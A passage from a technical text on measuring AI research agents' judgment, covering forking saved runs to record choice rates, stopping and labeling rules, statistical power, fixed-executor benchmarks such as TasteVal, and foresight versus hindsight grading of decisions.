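A fixed set works better when the real decision is also a choice from a list, as when a program asks a model which of 15 candidate experiments to run, because the set then includes every option. It also suits comparisons between many models, or between versions of one model during training, if the claim is only that one recognizes good steps more often than another. It is weak evidence of what an agent will do alone, unless open answers show that the list covers most of what the agent would suggest. This check has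 to be repeated for each new model, because a list built from older agents' answers may leave out the new model's best ideas.

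## Letting copies of the agent continue and recording what they choose

To find out what an agent does when nobody asks, the evaluator restores several copies of the run at the decision point and lets each one carry on. One copy isn't enough, because the same agent might choose differently the next time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the agent's messages, files, running jobs and remaining budget as they were at the decision point.
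2. Start several continuations, each with its own random seed and with nothing added to the context.
3. Stop each continuation by a rule fixed before any of them starts.
4. Label the option that each continuation took.

The share of copies that take an option is the agent's choice rate for it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used the first two steps of this method to find where coding agents' failed runs had gone wrong. They gave each copy the recorded messages, the steps left in its budget and a fresh seed, then recorded whether it solved the task rather than which option it took. Both measurements require restoring the run in the same way.

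### Restoring the run

The messages and the files have to come from the same moment. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves both after every turn of a coding agent. It saves the whole disk because the agent may have installed software outside its working folder. Each copy then writes to its own layer on top of the saved disk, so the copies can't overwrite each other's work.

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's errors can persist when an evaluator restores only part of its state. The agent read predictions of which compounds would block a potassium channel in the heart, then decided which ones to test in the laboratory. Faulty GPUs had corrupted some of the predictions, which changed 39 decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it recovered none of them, because the wrong numbers were still in the agent's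 context. Restoring the messages, variables and files from before the agent read the predictions, then continuing with correct ones, recovered all 39.

Running jobs are harder to copy. Liu and colleagues ban background processes so that they never have to save the computer's memory. But research agents often train a model in the background while they read or write, so a ban would change how they work. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that copies live processes along with their files in milliseconds. An experiment on a separately rented GPU machine would still need its own checkpoint. The evaluator could pick only decision points where nothing is running, but would then miss every choice about whether to stop a job early.

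Software made for other purposes may omit something from a fork or add something to it. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) deliberately discards an agent's pending actions when it forks a run. The system in *Planarian* (2026) gives a restored agent information about what happened after the restored point, so that it won't repeat a mistake. This helps the agent recover but would ruin a measurement, because the agent would know how its choice had turned out.

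The copies also need to start with only the budget the original agent had left. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with full budgets, the step at which the run was lost shifted by more than three steps in 4 of 10 trajectories.

Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands and checking that the results matched. This worked for 74% of trajectories, and they dropped the rest, which printed values that vary between runs. Dropping such runs would seriously weaken a test of research judgment, since projects with noisy results are the ones where it matters whether the agent reruns an experiment. Saving the state during the original run avoids this problem and means the evaluator doesn't have to repeat hours of training.

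### Free continuation and forced branching

In a free continuation, the agent chooses. In forced branching, the evaluator makes different copies take different options and compares how their projects turn out. Free continuations estimate $p(a)$, the probability that the agent chooses option $a$. Forced branches estimate $Q(a)$, the average result once it has taken that option. Together they give the result to expect from leaving the agent alone:

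$$V = \sum_a p(a)\,Q(a)$$

Suppose that, in the invented case of the two-point gain, 30% of free copies rerun the experiment and 70% write up the result. Suppose also that forced reruns lead to a sound paper 60% of the time and forced write-ups 20% of the time. Then $V = 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The forced branches show that rerunning works better for this agent, but only the free ones show how rarely it does so. (Whether the chosen step was a good one is a further question, because $Q$ also depends on how well the agent carries the step out.)

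An evaluator can also change what the agent sees. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results and reran the rest of the search. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention a party. Without that passage, the agent never learned whose party to look up. The experiment measures how much each document helped, but it doesn't show which documents the agent would have chosen.

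Results from guided branches are especially easy to misread as evidence of what an agent would choose if left undisturbed. In *SPROUT*, a model studies the test feedback from its failed attempts, picks a point to return to and writes the first action of the new branch. This raised Kimi K3's solve rate on one coding benchmark from 72.3% to 98.2%. The gain shows what the model can do with feedback and more attempts.

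### Forks built for training

Two recent systems fork agents' runs to produce training data, and an evaluator who borrowed either one unchanged would get misleading choice rates.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, select up to four steps from each run of a coding agent by the score

$$\text{score}(t) = H_t\,(1 + 0.6\,c_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the model's uncertainty about the words of its tool call and $c_t$ depends on the type of call: 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. They skip steps where $H_t$ is 0.4 or less. At each selected step, they restore the state, make the agent take a different action and let it continue once to the end. The difference between the two results rewards or penalizes the original action during training. After equal training time on the same hardware, their model solved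 41.7% of the test tasks, against 36.7% for a model trained on final results alone.

This selection suits training, because a model learns little from a step it would never change, but it is a poor rule for measurement. An agent that always writes up unchecked results may do so with no uncertainty, and the rule would then skip the habit that the evaluator needs to find. The score also depends on the type of action the agent took. At equal uncertainty, starting a draft (a file edit) scores higher than launching a rerun (a shell command), so the sample would contain too many points where the agent wrote up. Reading gets the lowest weight, although Shen and colleagues found that the step most responsible for a failed run was usually a read. In 35 of 47 failed runs, that step came no later than the agent's first edit.

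Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, first run the agent at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word. They save up to ten decision points from this run. At each one they keep the original decision and sample two alternatives at temperature 1, which allows more variety. Each alternative then continues at temperature 0, so later random choices don't obscure the effect of the decision. This gives at most $1 + 10 \times 2 = 21$ complete paths for each task. They merge duplicate decisions and keep a pair only if one decision led to success and the other to failure. They then use the resulting 1,150 pairs to train the model to prefer the successful decision.

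To measure how often the agent makes each choice, the evaluator should count every copy separately, even when several choose the same thing. If nine of ten copies write up the result, merging those nine hides how strongly the agent leans that way. The evaluator also has to keep the decision points where every option led to the same result, because the agent still made a choice there. The copies should run at the temperature the agent uses in practice, both at the fork and afterwards.

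### Repeats with nothing changed

Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical behavior. In another of Yi and colleagues' experiments, small models searched the scientific literature and judged whether it supported a claim. Some runs received search scores corrupted by a faulty GPU and others received the correct scores. The researchers also ran the correct version twice. In one large group of runs, which they had not selected for visible changes in the search results, the repeats differed about as much as the corrupted runs did:

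| What differed | Corrupted scores against correct | Correct scores against a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 3 of 382 | 4 of 382 |
| Sentences cited | 5 of 382 | 8 of 382 |
| Verdict | 2 of 382 | 2 of 382 |

Without the second correct run, the five changed citations might have looked like an effect of the corruption. Repeated runs can also confirm an effect. The researchers selected seven cases because the corruption changed their search results. In these cases, the agent's citations changed in the same way in all eight batches, while the correct runs agreed with each other.

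An evaluator who compares two sets of copies, such as one given a quiz and one not, needs to know how much the choices vary when nothing has changed. A quick check is to split the undisturbed copies randomly into two halves and compare their choices. If the halves differ by 15 points, a 15-point difference after a quiz is weak evidence that the quiz had an effect.

### When to stop

The stopping rule can change the score more than the choice of agent does. Suppose that the evaluator lets 100 copies of the invented run continue to the end and then scores the same records under three rules:

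| Stopping rule | Rerun | Tune | Write up | No choice yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next tool call | 8 | 4 | 18 | 70 |
| The first launch of an experiment or draft of the paper | 30 | 12 | 53 | 5 |
| The end of the run, counting any rerun before submission | 55 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

The rerun rate is 8%, 30% or 55%, depending on which of the three rules is used. Most copies begin by opening a log, so the next tool call is weak evidence of what they chose. The last rule gives credit to copies that draft first and check later. The agent's owner may care only that the check eventually happens, but by then the copies have seen new results and made several more decisions. The second rule is the most sensible for scoring this one decision, with a cap on how much budget a copy may use before it commits.

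Copies that reach the cap should stay in the total as "no choice". Dropping them would raise the rate under the first rule from 8% to 27% (8 of 30). Such copies may be common, since 31% of continuations in Shen and colleagues' study ran out of budget. The share was 62% when the original run was long and had hit the limit, and 6% when the original agent had submitted its work.

Scoring the same continuations under several rules is also efficient. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares rules for when a coding agent should stop. Applying these rules to the same recorded runs gave as much precision as separate runs on 6.5 to 16.5 times as many tasks. The evaluator should still name the main rule in advance, because otherwise they might be tempted to report whichever rule favors the agent.

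### Labeling the hard cases

Some continuations don't fit any option neatly. The evaluator should write the labeling rules before reading the continuations, include an "other" label, and hide the quiz answers and final results from whoever does the labeling.

An agent may launch the reruns and draft the paper while they run, which is a good use of time. The label should depend on whether the agent waits for the reruns before it finishes the paper. If it leaves the result blank or marks it provisional, the label should be "rerun". If it submits the paper before the reruns finish, the label should be "write up". If the record doesn't show which happened, the evaluator can use "both" and report the rerun rate as a range. For example, if 12 of the 53 write-ups in the table were really "both", the rerun rate would lie between 30% and 42%.

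Postponing is different from choosing, so the copy should run until it commits or reaches the cap. An agent that takes twenty steps to read logs may be acting wisely, since the logs might show that the gain comes from a bug. But if the copy uses so much of its budget that it can no longer do the reruns, it has given up that option, and the label should record this.

Other agents make a choice without explicitly deciding. One might format the table of scores, add a caption, and then write a paragraph on why the method works, without mentioning a rerun. The label is still "write up", but a separate note that it never considered an alternative will help explain the choice later.

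It can be hard to tell when a drifting agent made its choice. Shen and colleagues asked several language models to mark the first mistake in each run, and GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed exactly on only 21 of 57 runs. Edits made up 31% of the steps that the models marked, but only 6% of the steps where the chance of success fell most. The models tended to mark a wrong idea when it reached the code, after the agent had adopted it. Naming the option a copy took should be easier than finding its first mistake, but two people should still label a sample independently. If the agent seems to have decided before the saved point to write up its work, the evaluator can also fork the run a few steps earlier.

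Finally, an agent may change course. Suppose it starts drafting, finds an old log in which the baseline did better on another seed, and then launches the reruns. The evaluator should still record drafting as its first choice, because the log was new evidence and created a new decision point. If the agent reverses within a step or two, before it has learned anything new or used many resources, the evaluator should record the new choice instead. The evaluator has to decide in advance how late a reversal can come and still replace the first choice.

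### How many continuations to run

If an agent chooses an option with probability $p$, the standard error of the rate measured from $k$ independent continuations is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

At $p = 0.6$, the standard error is about 15 points for 10 continuations and 5 points for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The same rule applies to whole benchmarks, where *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. When two agents are compared using 10 continuations each, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points, so only very large differences would be detectable.

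The formula fails when every copy does the same thing. If 10 of 10 copies write up the result, the formula gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Shen and colleagues use, gives a 95% range of 72% to 100%.

A score usually averages over many decision points, and these differ from each other. With $m$ points and $k$ continuations at each,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}}$$

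where $B$ is the variance of the true choice rates between points and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ within them. Suppose that the average rate is 0.6 and that the rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 between points. Then $B = 0.09$ and $W = 0.15$, and 200 continuations give very different precision depending on how the evaluator divides them:

| Decision points | Continuations at each | Standard error |
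|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 21 points |
| 20 | 10 | 7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |

An evaluator who treated all 200 continuations as independent would report 3.5 points in every row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against this mistake, since extra runs improve the estimate for each task but don't add new tasks. Decision points from the same project also tend to be similar, so 200 decision points from five projects would be less informative than the table suggests.

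Repeats add even less when the agent is consistent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. On only 35 tasks did the agent succeed in some runs and fail in others. These results cover success rather than choices, but if choices are similarly stable, most repeats will just confirm the first run.

For an average score, then, more points are usually better than more continuations. But one continuation per point can't show whether the agent would make the same choice again, which matters when the evaluator wants to compare it with a stated choice at that point. New points also cost more, because someone has to find them, save the state and write the labeling rules. If a new point costs $r$ times as much as a continuation, the most efficient number of continuations at each is

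$$k = \sqrt{\frac{rW}{B}}$$

With the values above, this is about 2 if $r = 2$ and about 6 if $r = 20$.

An evaluator can also begin with a few continuations everywhere and add more where they would change a conclusion. Shen and colleagues began with 8 at regular intervals along each run and went up to 32 around the largest drop in the chance of success. In 34 of 47 runs, that drop then shrank so much that another became the largest. A point picked because it looks extreme will usually look less extreme with more data, so its final estimate should come only from continuations run after it was picked.

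A quiz takes much less compute because it needs only one reply. A continuation needs as many replies as the agent takes to commit, plus a restored machine and perhaps GPU time. Quiz answers vary too, so a fair comparison is between ten continuations and ten quizzes. If the agent takes 12 replies to commit, and each uses about as much compute as a quiz reply, the continuations use about 12 times as much model compute, not counting the machines. The machines can add a lot to this. Forking took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours in Li and colleagues' training run, and in a timed sample, creating the forks took longer than running the agent in them (36 seconds against 28 per batch).

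Stopping each copy once it commits to a choice saves the most money. If a project has $3,000 left to spend and each copy spends $60 before it commits, ten continuations cost $600, while letting all ten finish could cost $30,000.

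## Telling a bad choice from bad execution

An evaluator who knows which step an agent named or took still needs a way to tell whether it was a good one. The project's final result is an unreliable test, because an agent can carry out a good step badly or succeed with a poor one by luck.

In the invented case of the two-point gain, suppose one agent launches the reruns but loads the wrong model file, gets meaningless scores and abandons a method that works. Another agent writes up the gain without checking it, and the gain happens to be real. Scoring by results would fail the first agent and pass the second. The problem is execution noise, which is variation in results caused by how an agent carried out a step rather than which step it chose.

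This noise can make a single result nearly useless as a grade. Suppose projects succeed 50% of the time after the better of two steps and 40% after the worse, and the evaluator tries each step once. Only the better step succeeds in 30% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.6), and only the worse one in 20% (0.5 × 0.4). In the other half, both succeed or both fail.

An evaluator can keep execution noise out of the record either by asking the agent which step it would take or by recording only which step a continuing agent attempts. The noise enters when the evaluator uses results to decide which step deserved credit. Asking the agent doesn't by itself avoid this problem, because a quiz needs an answer key as much as an action score does.

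The results also depend on who carries out the step. Suppose a properly done rerun leads to a sound paper 50% of the time, and a properly done write-up 40% of the time. If the agent does 70% of its reruns and 95% of its write-ups properly, and botched attempts always fail, the success rates become 35% and 38%, so the write-up looks better even though the rerun is the better step. Those rates help predict what this agent will achieve alone, but they would mislead anyone judging whether it can tell which step is better.

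### Giving every agent the same executor

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes coding skill out of the comparison by having one fixed model do all the coding. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8, the Coder, implements it on a single H100 GPU and writes a report with no conclusions or suggestions. The Researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment. This continues until the Researcher has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. If a description lacks something important, the Coder must return the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap, so that the Coder's judgment doesn't make up for a vague plan.

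The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the solutions, but they describe one they left out of the test. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, including German and Zulu. The training program is fixed except for a few settings, and the score is the trained model's average prediction error over the nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to train on an equal share of unfiltered text from each language, as a baseline for later selections.

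For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder with the same budgets and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

Here $s^*$ is the lower of the two runs' final scores. $C$ is the full 40 hours for the lower-scoring run, and the GPU time taken to first reach $s^*$ for the higher-scoring run. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours therefore has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2.

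Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. The figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results to the human scale using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The intervals for the next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60), include 1, so either could be no better than the experts.

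Opus 5.5's advantage in speed was clearer than its advantage in quality. Its final score averaged 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

Dividing the work could have hidden some of a model's judgment, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, and the difference could easily be chance. This suggests that dividing the work did little harm. But the separate Coder was also Opus 4.8, so coding skill was almost the same in both setups, and the comparison can't show how much of a model's good judgment would be hidden if it coded poorly and had to do both jobs.

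A fixed executor is the same for every agent, but its work still varies from one attempt to the next. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated part of this variation by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new training seeds. Changing only the seed moved a score by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. They did not measure how much variation the Coder adds by implementing the same description in different ways.

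The choice of executor also affects whether an experiment is sound. In Kanke's *rTaste*, model auditors judged that 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 were unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator should therefore use at least two executors and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

The same method can grade both choices collected on separate forks. The evaluator writes the stated choice and the continued choice as instructions of similar detail, and one executor carries out both from copies of the same saved state. Any difference in average results then comes from the steps, not from the agent's coding. The evaluator must avoid improving a step while describing it. For example, if an agent reran only the new method, describing its step as "Rerun both methods with five seeds each and compare the averages" would give it credit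 for a better plan than the one it followed.

### An answer that has consequences

*TasteVal* is hard to classify as a test of answers or of actions. The Researcher only writes descriptions, much like answers to an open quiz, but the Coder then carries them out. This uses up GPU time, and the Researcher has to continue from the result. Each description is therefore a binding choice, so the objection that an agent gives up nothing by answering doesn't apply.

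It doesn't answer the objection about noticing. The Researcher's only job is to propose experiments, so it never has to notice that a decision is due. It also has to use the entire GPU budget. The agent in the invented case could not make the mistake of drafting a paper here when it should rerun. The agent that cut its exploration short in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not have stopped experimenting either, although it could still have spent the remaining time on small variations.

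The score also covers a whole run. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the experts about 49, and the multiplier doesn't show which of those choices were good. An evaluator can use the score to compare agents, but not to decide whether an agent's answer or its action was better at one decision point.

### Improving a metric and judging research

A more basic objection is that *TasteVal* measures how well a model improves a number. Every task gives the Researcher a clean, quickly computed score on validation data that resembles the final test. But much of research is deciding what to measure, or whether a result means anything.

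The transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed give this objection some support. In them, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, which is the mistake in the invented case, yet it still had a multiplier of 1.72. An agent can make progress on a metric while accepting some gains that are only noise, because later experiments and the final choice of submission can correct for them. A paper that reports one of those gains doesn't have these later checks.

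Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the clean signal on four tasks by hiding the validation data and not telling the model how they would compute the score. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the clean signal, so the lower figures understate how well the models would do against people facing the same uncertainty.

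In these runs the models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that it thought would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good measure is an important part of research judgment, and the standard version of *TasteVal* leaves it out.

The models also succeeded without new ideas, which is another sign that the test was narrow. A language model classified 540 of their final submissions by whether they followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a known part or invented something. It found no inventions among them or among the human submissions, 72% of which combined known parts. The tasks may not reward invention within 40 GPU hours, so these results are weak evidence of whether models would invent something when a project needed it.

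The objection shows only that the score measures part of research judgment rather than all of it. With a limited budget, an agent still needs judgment to decide which experiment to run, interpret the result and drop a weak idea, even when someone else has set the goal. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they measure these decisions and not the choice of problem.

Designing a study and choosing its question seem to be separate skills. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models in political economy against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political economy is very different from training language models, but the result is a reason not to use a good *TasteVal* score as evidence that an agent can set its own research agenda.

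### Running every option

A project may do well after a choice simply because every option was good. Running the rejected options in forced branches can reveal this.

Kanke also ran every option, using experiments that the agents devised themselves. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies. In the team, two copies proposed experiments, a third criticized them and a fourth chose the final five. A model refused the paper in one of the 84 runs, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

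Each agent first committed to its five experiments and their thresholds, then estimated each experiment's chance of passing and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate executor attempted each experiment, after which the result was deleted and the evaluation was run again on a new machine to check that the result was real. Three model auditors then judged whether the work was sound and ranked each set of five by research value.

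The agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first was the favorite almost as often, only 3 percentage points less, with an interval on the difference from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of the sets, because agents tended to rank their ideas in the order they had written them. Agents also tended to write the more obvious ideas first. Models given only the paper included 61% of the experiments written first in their lists of follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

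The forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the average pass rate on the other papers. But fresh copies of the same models did about as well, so the agents' own searches and reading of the code gave them no measurable advantage.

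The ranking is a weaker test of the agents' choices because they knew all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. Kanke suggests that agents might think harder if their ranking determined which experiments ran, and proposes giving them a budget to divide among their own experiments.

An evaluator can make the agent's ranking determine what it works with next and still compare all five options. The evaluator truthfully tells the agent that its project will continue only from its first choice, then runs the other four on separate forks to learn what the agent missed, and never shows it those results.

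The auditors' favorites are also an imperfect standard for judging the agents' choices. The auditors saw the results before ranking the experiments, and they ranked sound experiments higher if they had passed their thresholds, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. The agents may therefore have beaten a random pick partly by choosing experiments that were likely to pass, rather than those worth running. Passing is a poor measure of an experiment's value. Reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, and no clear answer in a fifth of those that passed.

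### How many runs it takes

Kanke had each experiment implemented once, which is enough to compare averages over 415 experiments but not to decide whether one particular step was better than another. For that, the evaluator has to repeat both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each option needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

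runs. With rates of 50% and 40%, this is about 385 runs per option, or 770 in all.

Failures unrelated to the choice make the difference harder to detect. Suppose that 30% of runs fail because a rented machine crashes or the agent makes a coding error that it could have made after either step. The success rates fall to 0.7 × 50% = 35% and 0.7 × 40% = 28%. The difference between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, and the number of runs needed to detect it nearly doubles.

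| | Success rates compared | Runs per option |
|---|---|---|
| No unrelated failures | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 30% unrelated failures, counted as failed projects | 35% and 28% | 687 |
| 30% unrelated failures, identified and left out | 50% and 40% | 550, of which 385 count |

Identifying the unrelated failures thus saves about 140 runs per option, but is easy to do unfairly. A crash caused by a power cut is unrelated to the choice, but a crash that happens because the agent chose a model too large for the GPU's memory should count. Whoever sorts the failures shouldn't know which option the evaluator expects to win.

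The cost of settling one decision depends mostly on how long the project is. Kanke's experiments cost about $3 each when a single researcher proposed them, so 770 of them would cost around $2,400. An average Opus 5.5 run in *TasteVal* cost $282, so the same comparison would cost about $217,000. The six-day projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study cost $3,000 each, so 770 runs like those would cost $2.3 million.

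Scoring how well a project went, rather than just whether it succeeded, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the average results of two options differ by half a standard deviation, about 63 runs per option are enough. The evaluator could also stop each run soon after the chosen step, so that less can go wrong, but would then miss benefits that appear only later. Measuring how often an agent chooses each option takes far fewer runs than finding out whether its choice was right.

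### Grading the decision without its result

Foresight grading avoids execution noise by judging a choice only on what the agent knew at the time. Hindsight grading also uses what happened afterwards. For example, the judge in Anthropic's next-step test knew how each session had ended.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, wrote a grading prompt of each kind. They wanted to turn an agent's past run into advice for a second attempt, and they used both prompts in simpler methods that they compared with their own. The foresight grader sees the trajectory up to and including an action, but not the action's result. Its prompt includes the instruction "Judge the DECISION, not the outcome". A well-founded action therefore counts as a good decision even if it fails for unforeseeable reasons, and a lucky guess counts as a bad one.

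Before giving a grade, the grader has to name the evidence in the trajectory that justified the action, or say what the agent should have checked first. It then gives 0 for a justified decision, −1 for a poorly justified one and −2 for a serious, avoidable mistake. In the invented case, it should mark the agent down for writing up the result, even if the gain later proves real, because nothing in the trajectory shows how much the scores vary between seeds.

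The prompt also covers whether the action is "well-formed and correctly parameterized", so an agent that launches the right rerun with a mistyped setting could lose marks for the typo. Before using the prompt to score research judgment, an evaluator should change it to grade the choice of step and the quality of the command separately.

The hindsight prompt shows the grader the complete trajectory and asks what each action contributed to it. An action that looked reasonable at the time can lose marks if later events undid it or made it unnecessary. (Neither grader sees whether the task's final test passed.) Liu and colleagues gave the two sets of grades to four agents as feedback, then measured how often the agents completed difficult computer tasks on a new attempt:

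| Agent | First attempt | New attempt with hindsight grades | New attempt with foresight grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Neither kind was consistently better, and Liu and colleagues' method beat both with all four agents. But the experiment measured how useful the feedback was, not how accurate the grades were. An unfair grade can still help an agent about to repeat the same task, because knowing that a step led nowhere saves time even if no one could have foreseen it.

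Foresight grading has a large practical advantage for comparing answers with actions. The grader can read the choice the agent states and the choice it makes when it continues working as two possible next steps from the same trajectory, without knowing which is which. The run can stop once the agent commits to a choice. The evaluator should remove the agent's explanations before grading, because an answer usually comes with reasons while an action may not, and the grader might reward the reasons.

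Grading without hindsight depends on the grader knowing what a good decision looks like. If the grader shares the agent's blind spots, it will approve the agent's mistakes. With hindsight, the project's results can show that the grader was wrong. They can also show that a step which looked wasteful was useful, although the grader then has to separate what the agent could have expected from what it found by luck.

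### Ideas before and after execution

Human experts also misjudge plans before anyone has carried them out. In an earlier study, experts had scored written research ideas, some from human researchers and some from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from that study, on a topic the researcher had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

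| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though these differences could be due to chance when each idea's scores are averaged into one data point. The stronger finding is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

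Bad execution doesn't seem to explain this. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally on faithfulness to the original idea and on code quality. The researchers changed some details, and in six projects based on AI ideas they used automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. But the researchers working on AI ideas spent fewer hours on average (94 against 113), so a difference in effort may have contributed.

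The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, high costs and methods that barely improved on simple ones. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases.

This finding counts against grading stated choices by how good they sound, because a quiz collects the same kind of short written plan that the experts overrated. The study concerned ideas for whole projects, though, and a next step such as rerunning an experiment is easier to judge in advance because the grader can see the evidence for it. Random assignment averaged out much of the luck in individual projects, so the study supports using results to compare groups of choices, not to grade each choice by its own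 result.

An evaluator can use results in the same way to check a foresight grader. The grader chooses between two steps at each of 385 decision points, and a fixed executor carries out each step once. If the chosen steps lead to success 50% of the time and the rejected ones 40%, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This takes 770 runs, the same number as settling a single decision, but may take more if many of the decision points come from the same few projects. A grader that passes can mark further answers and actions of the same kind without more runs. If the chosen steps do no better than the rejected ones, the evaluator has no evidence that the grades measure more than how sensible a step sounds.

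## What to conclude when the answer and the action differ

If an agent names the better step on one fork and takes a worse one on another, that single mismatch is only weak evidence of a knowing-doing gap, in which the agent correctly identifies the best step but doesn't take it. The same agent will often choose differently on two forks by chance, and several other causes can produce the same pattern.

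### How often they would differ by chance

Suppose an agent picks one of two options 70% of the time, both when an evaluator asks and when it works undisturbed. It has no gap at all. But an answer from one fork will match an action from another only 58% of the time:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

With any number of options, the expected agreement is $\sum_i p_i q_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that the agent names option $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that it takes it.

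The rate at which answers and actions agree is therefore a poor measure of the gap between them. An agent that recommends a rerun 95% of the time and does one 85% of the time has a real gap of 10 percentage points, yet its answers and actions agree in about 82% of pairs, far more often than they do for the agent with no gap.

The evaluator should compare the two rates instead. In the invented case of the two-point gain, where 80 of 100 answers favored the rerun but only 30 of 100 undisturbed copies carried it out, the difference is

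$$0.80 - 0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.12$$

which is far too large to be chance.

An average over many decision points can still hide a gap. If the agent's answers are more cautious than its actions at half the points and less cautious at the other half, the differences cancel out. To catch this, the evaluator can run two quizzes and two continuations at every point and calculate

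$$D = A_{QQ} + A_{AA} - 2A_{QA}$$

Here $A_{QQ}$ is how often the two answers agree, $A_{AA}$ is how often the two actions agree, and $A_{QA}$ is how often an answer agrees with an action. The expected value of $D$ is the average of $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ over the points. It is zero if the agent chooses with the same probabilities in both settings and positive if it doesn't. For the agent with no gap, it is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.

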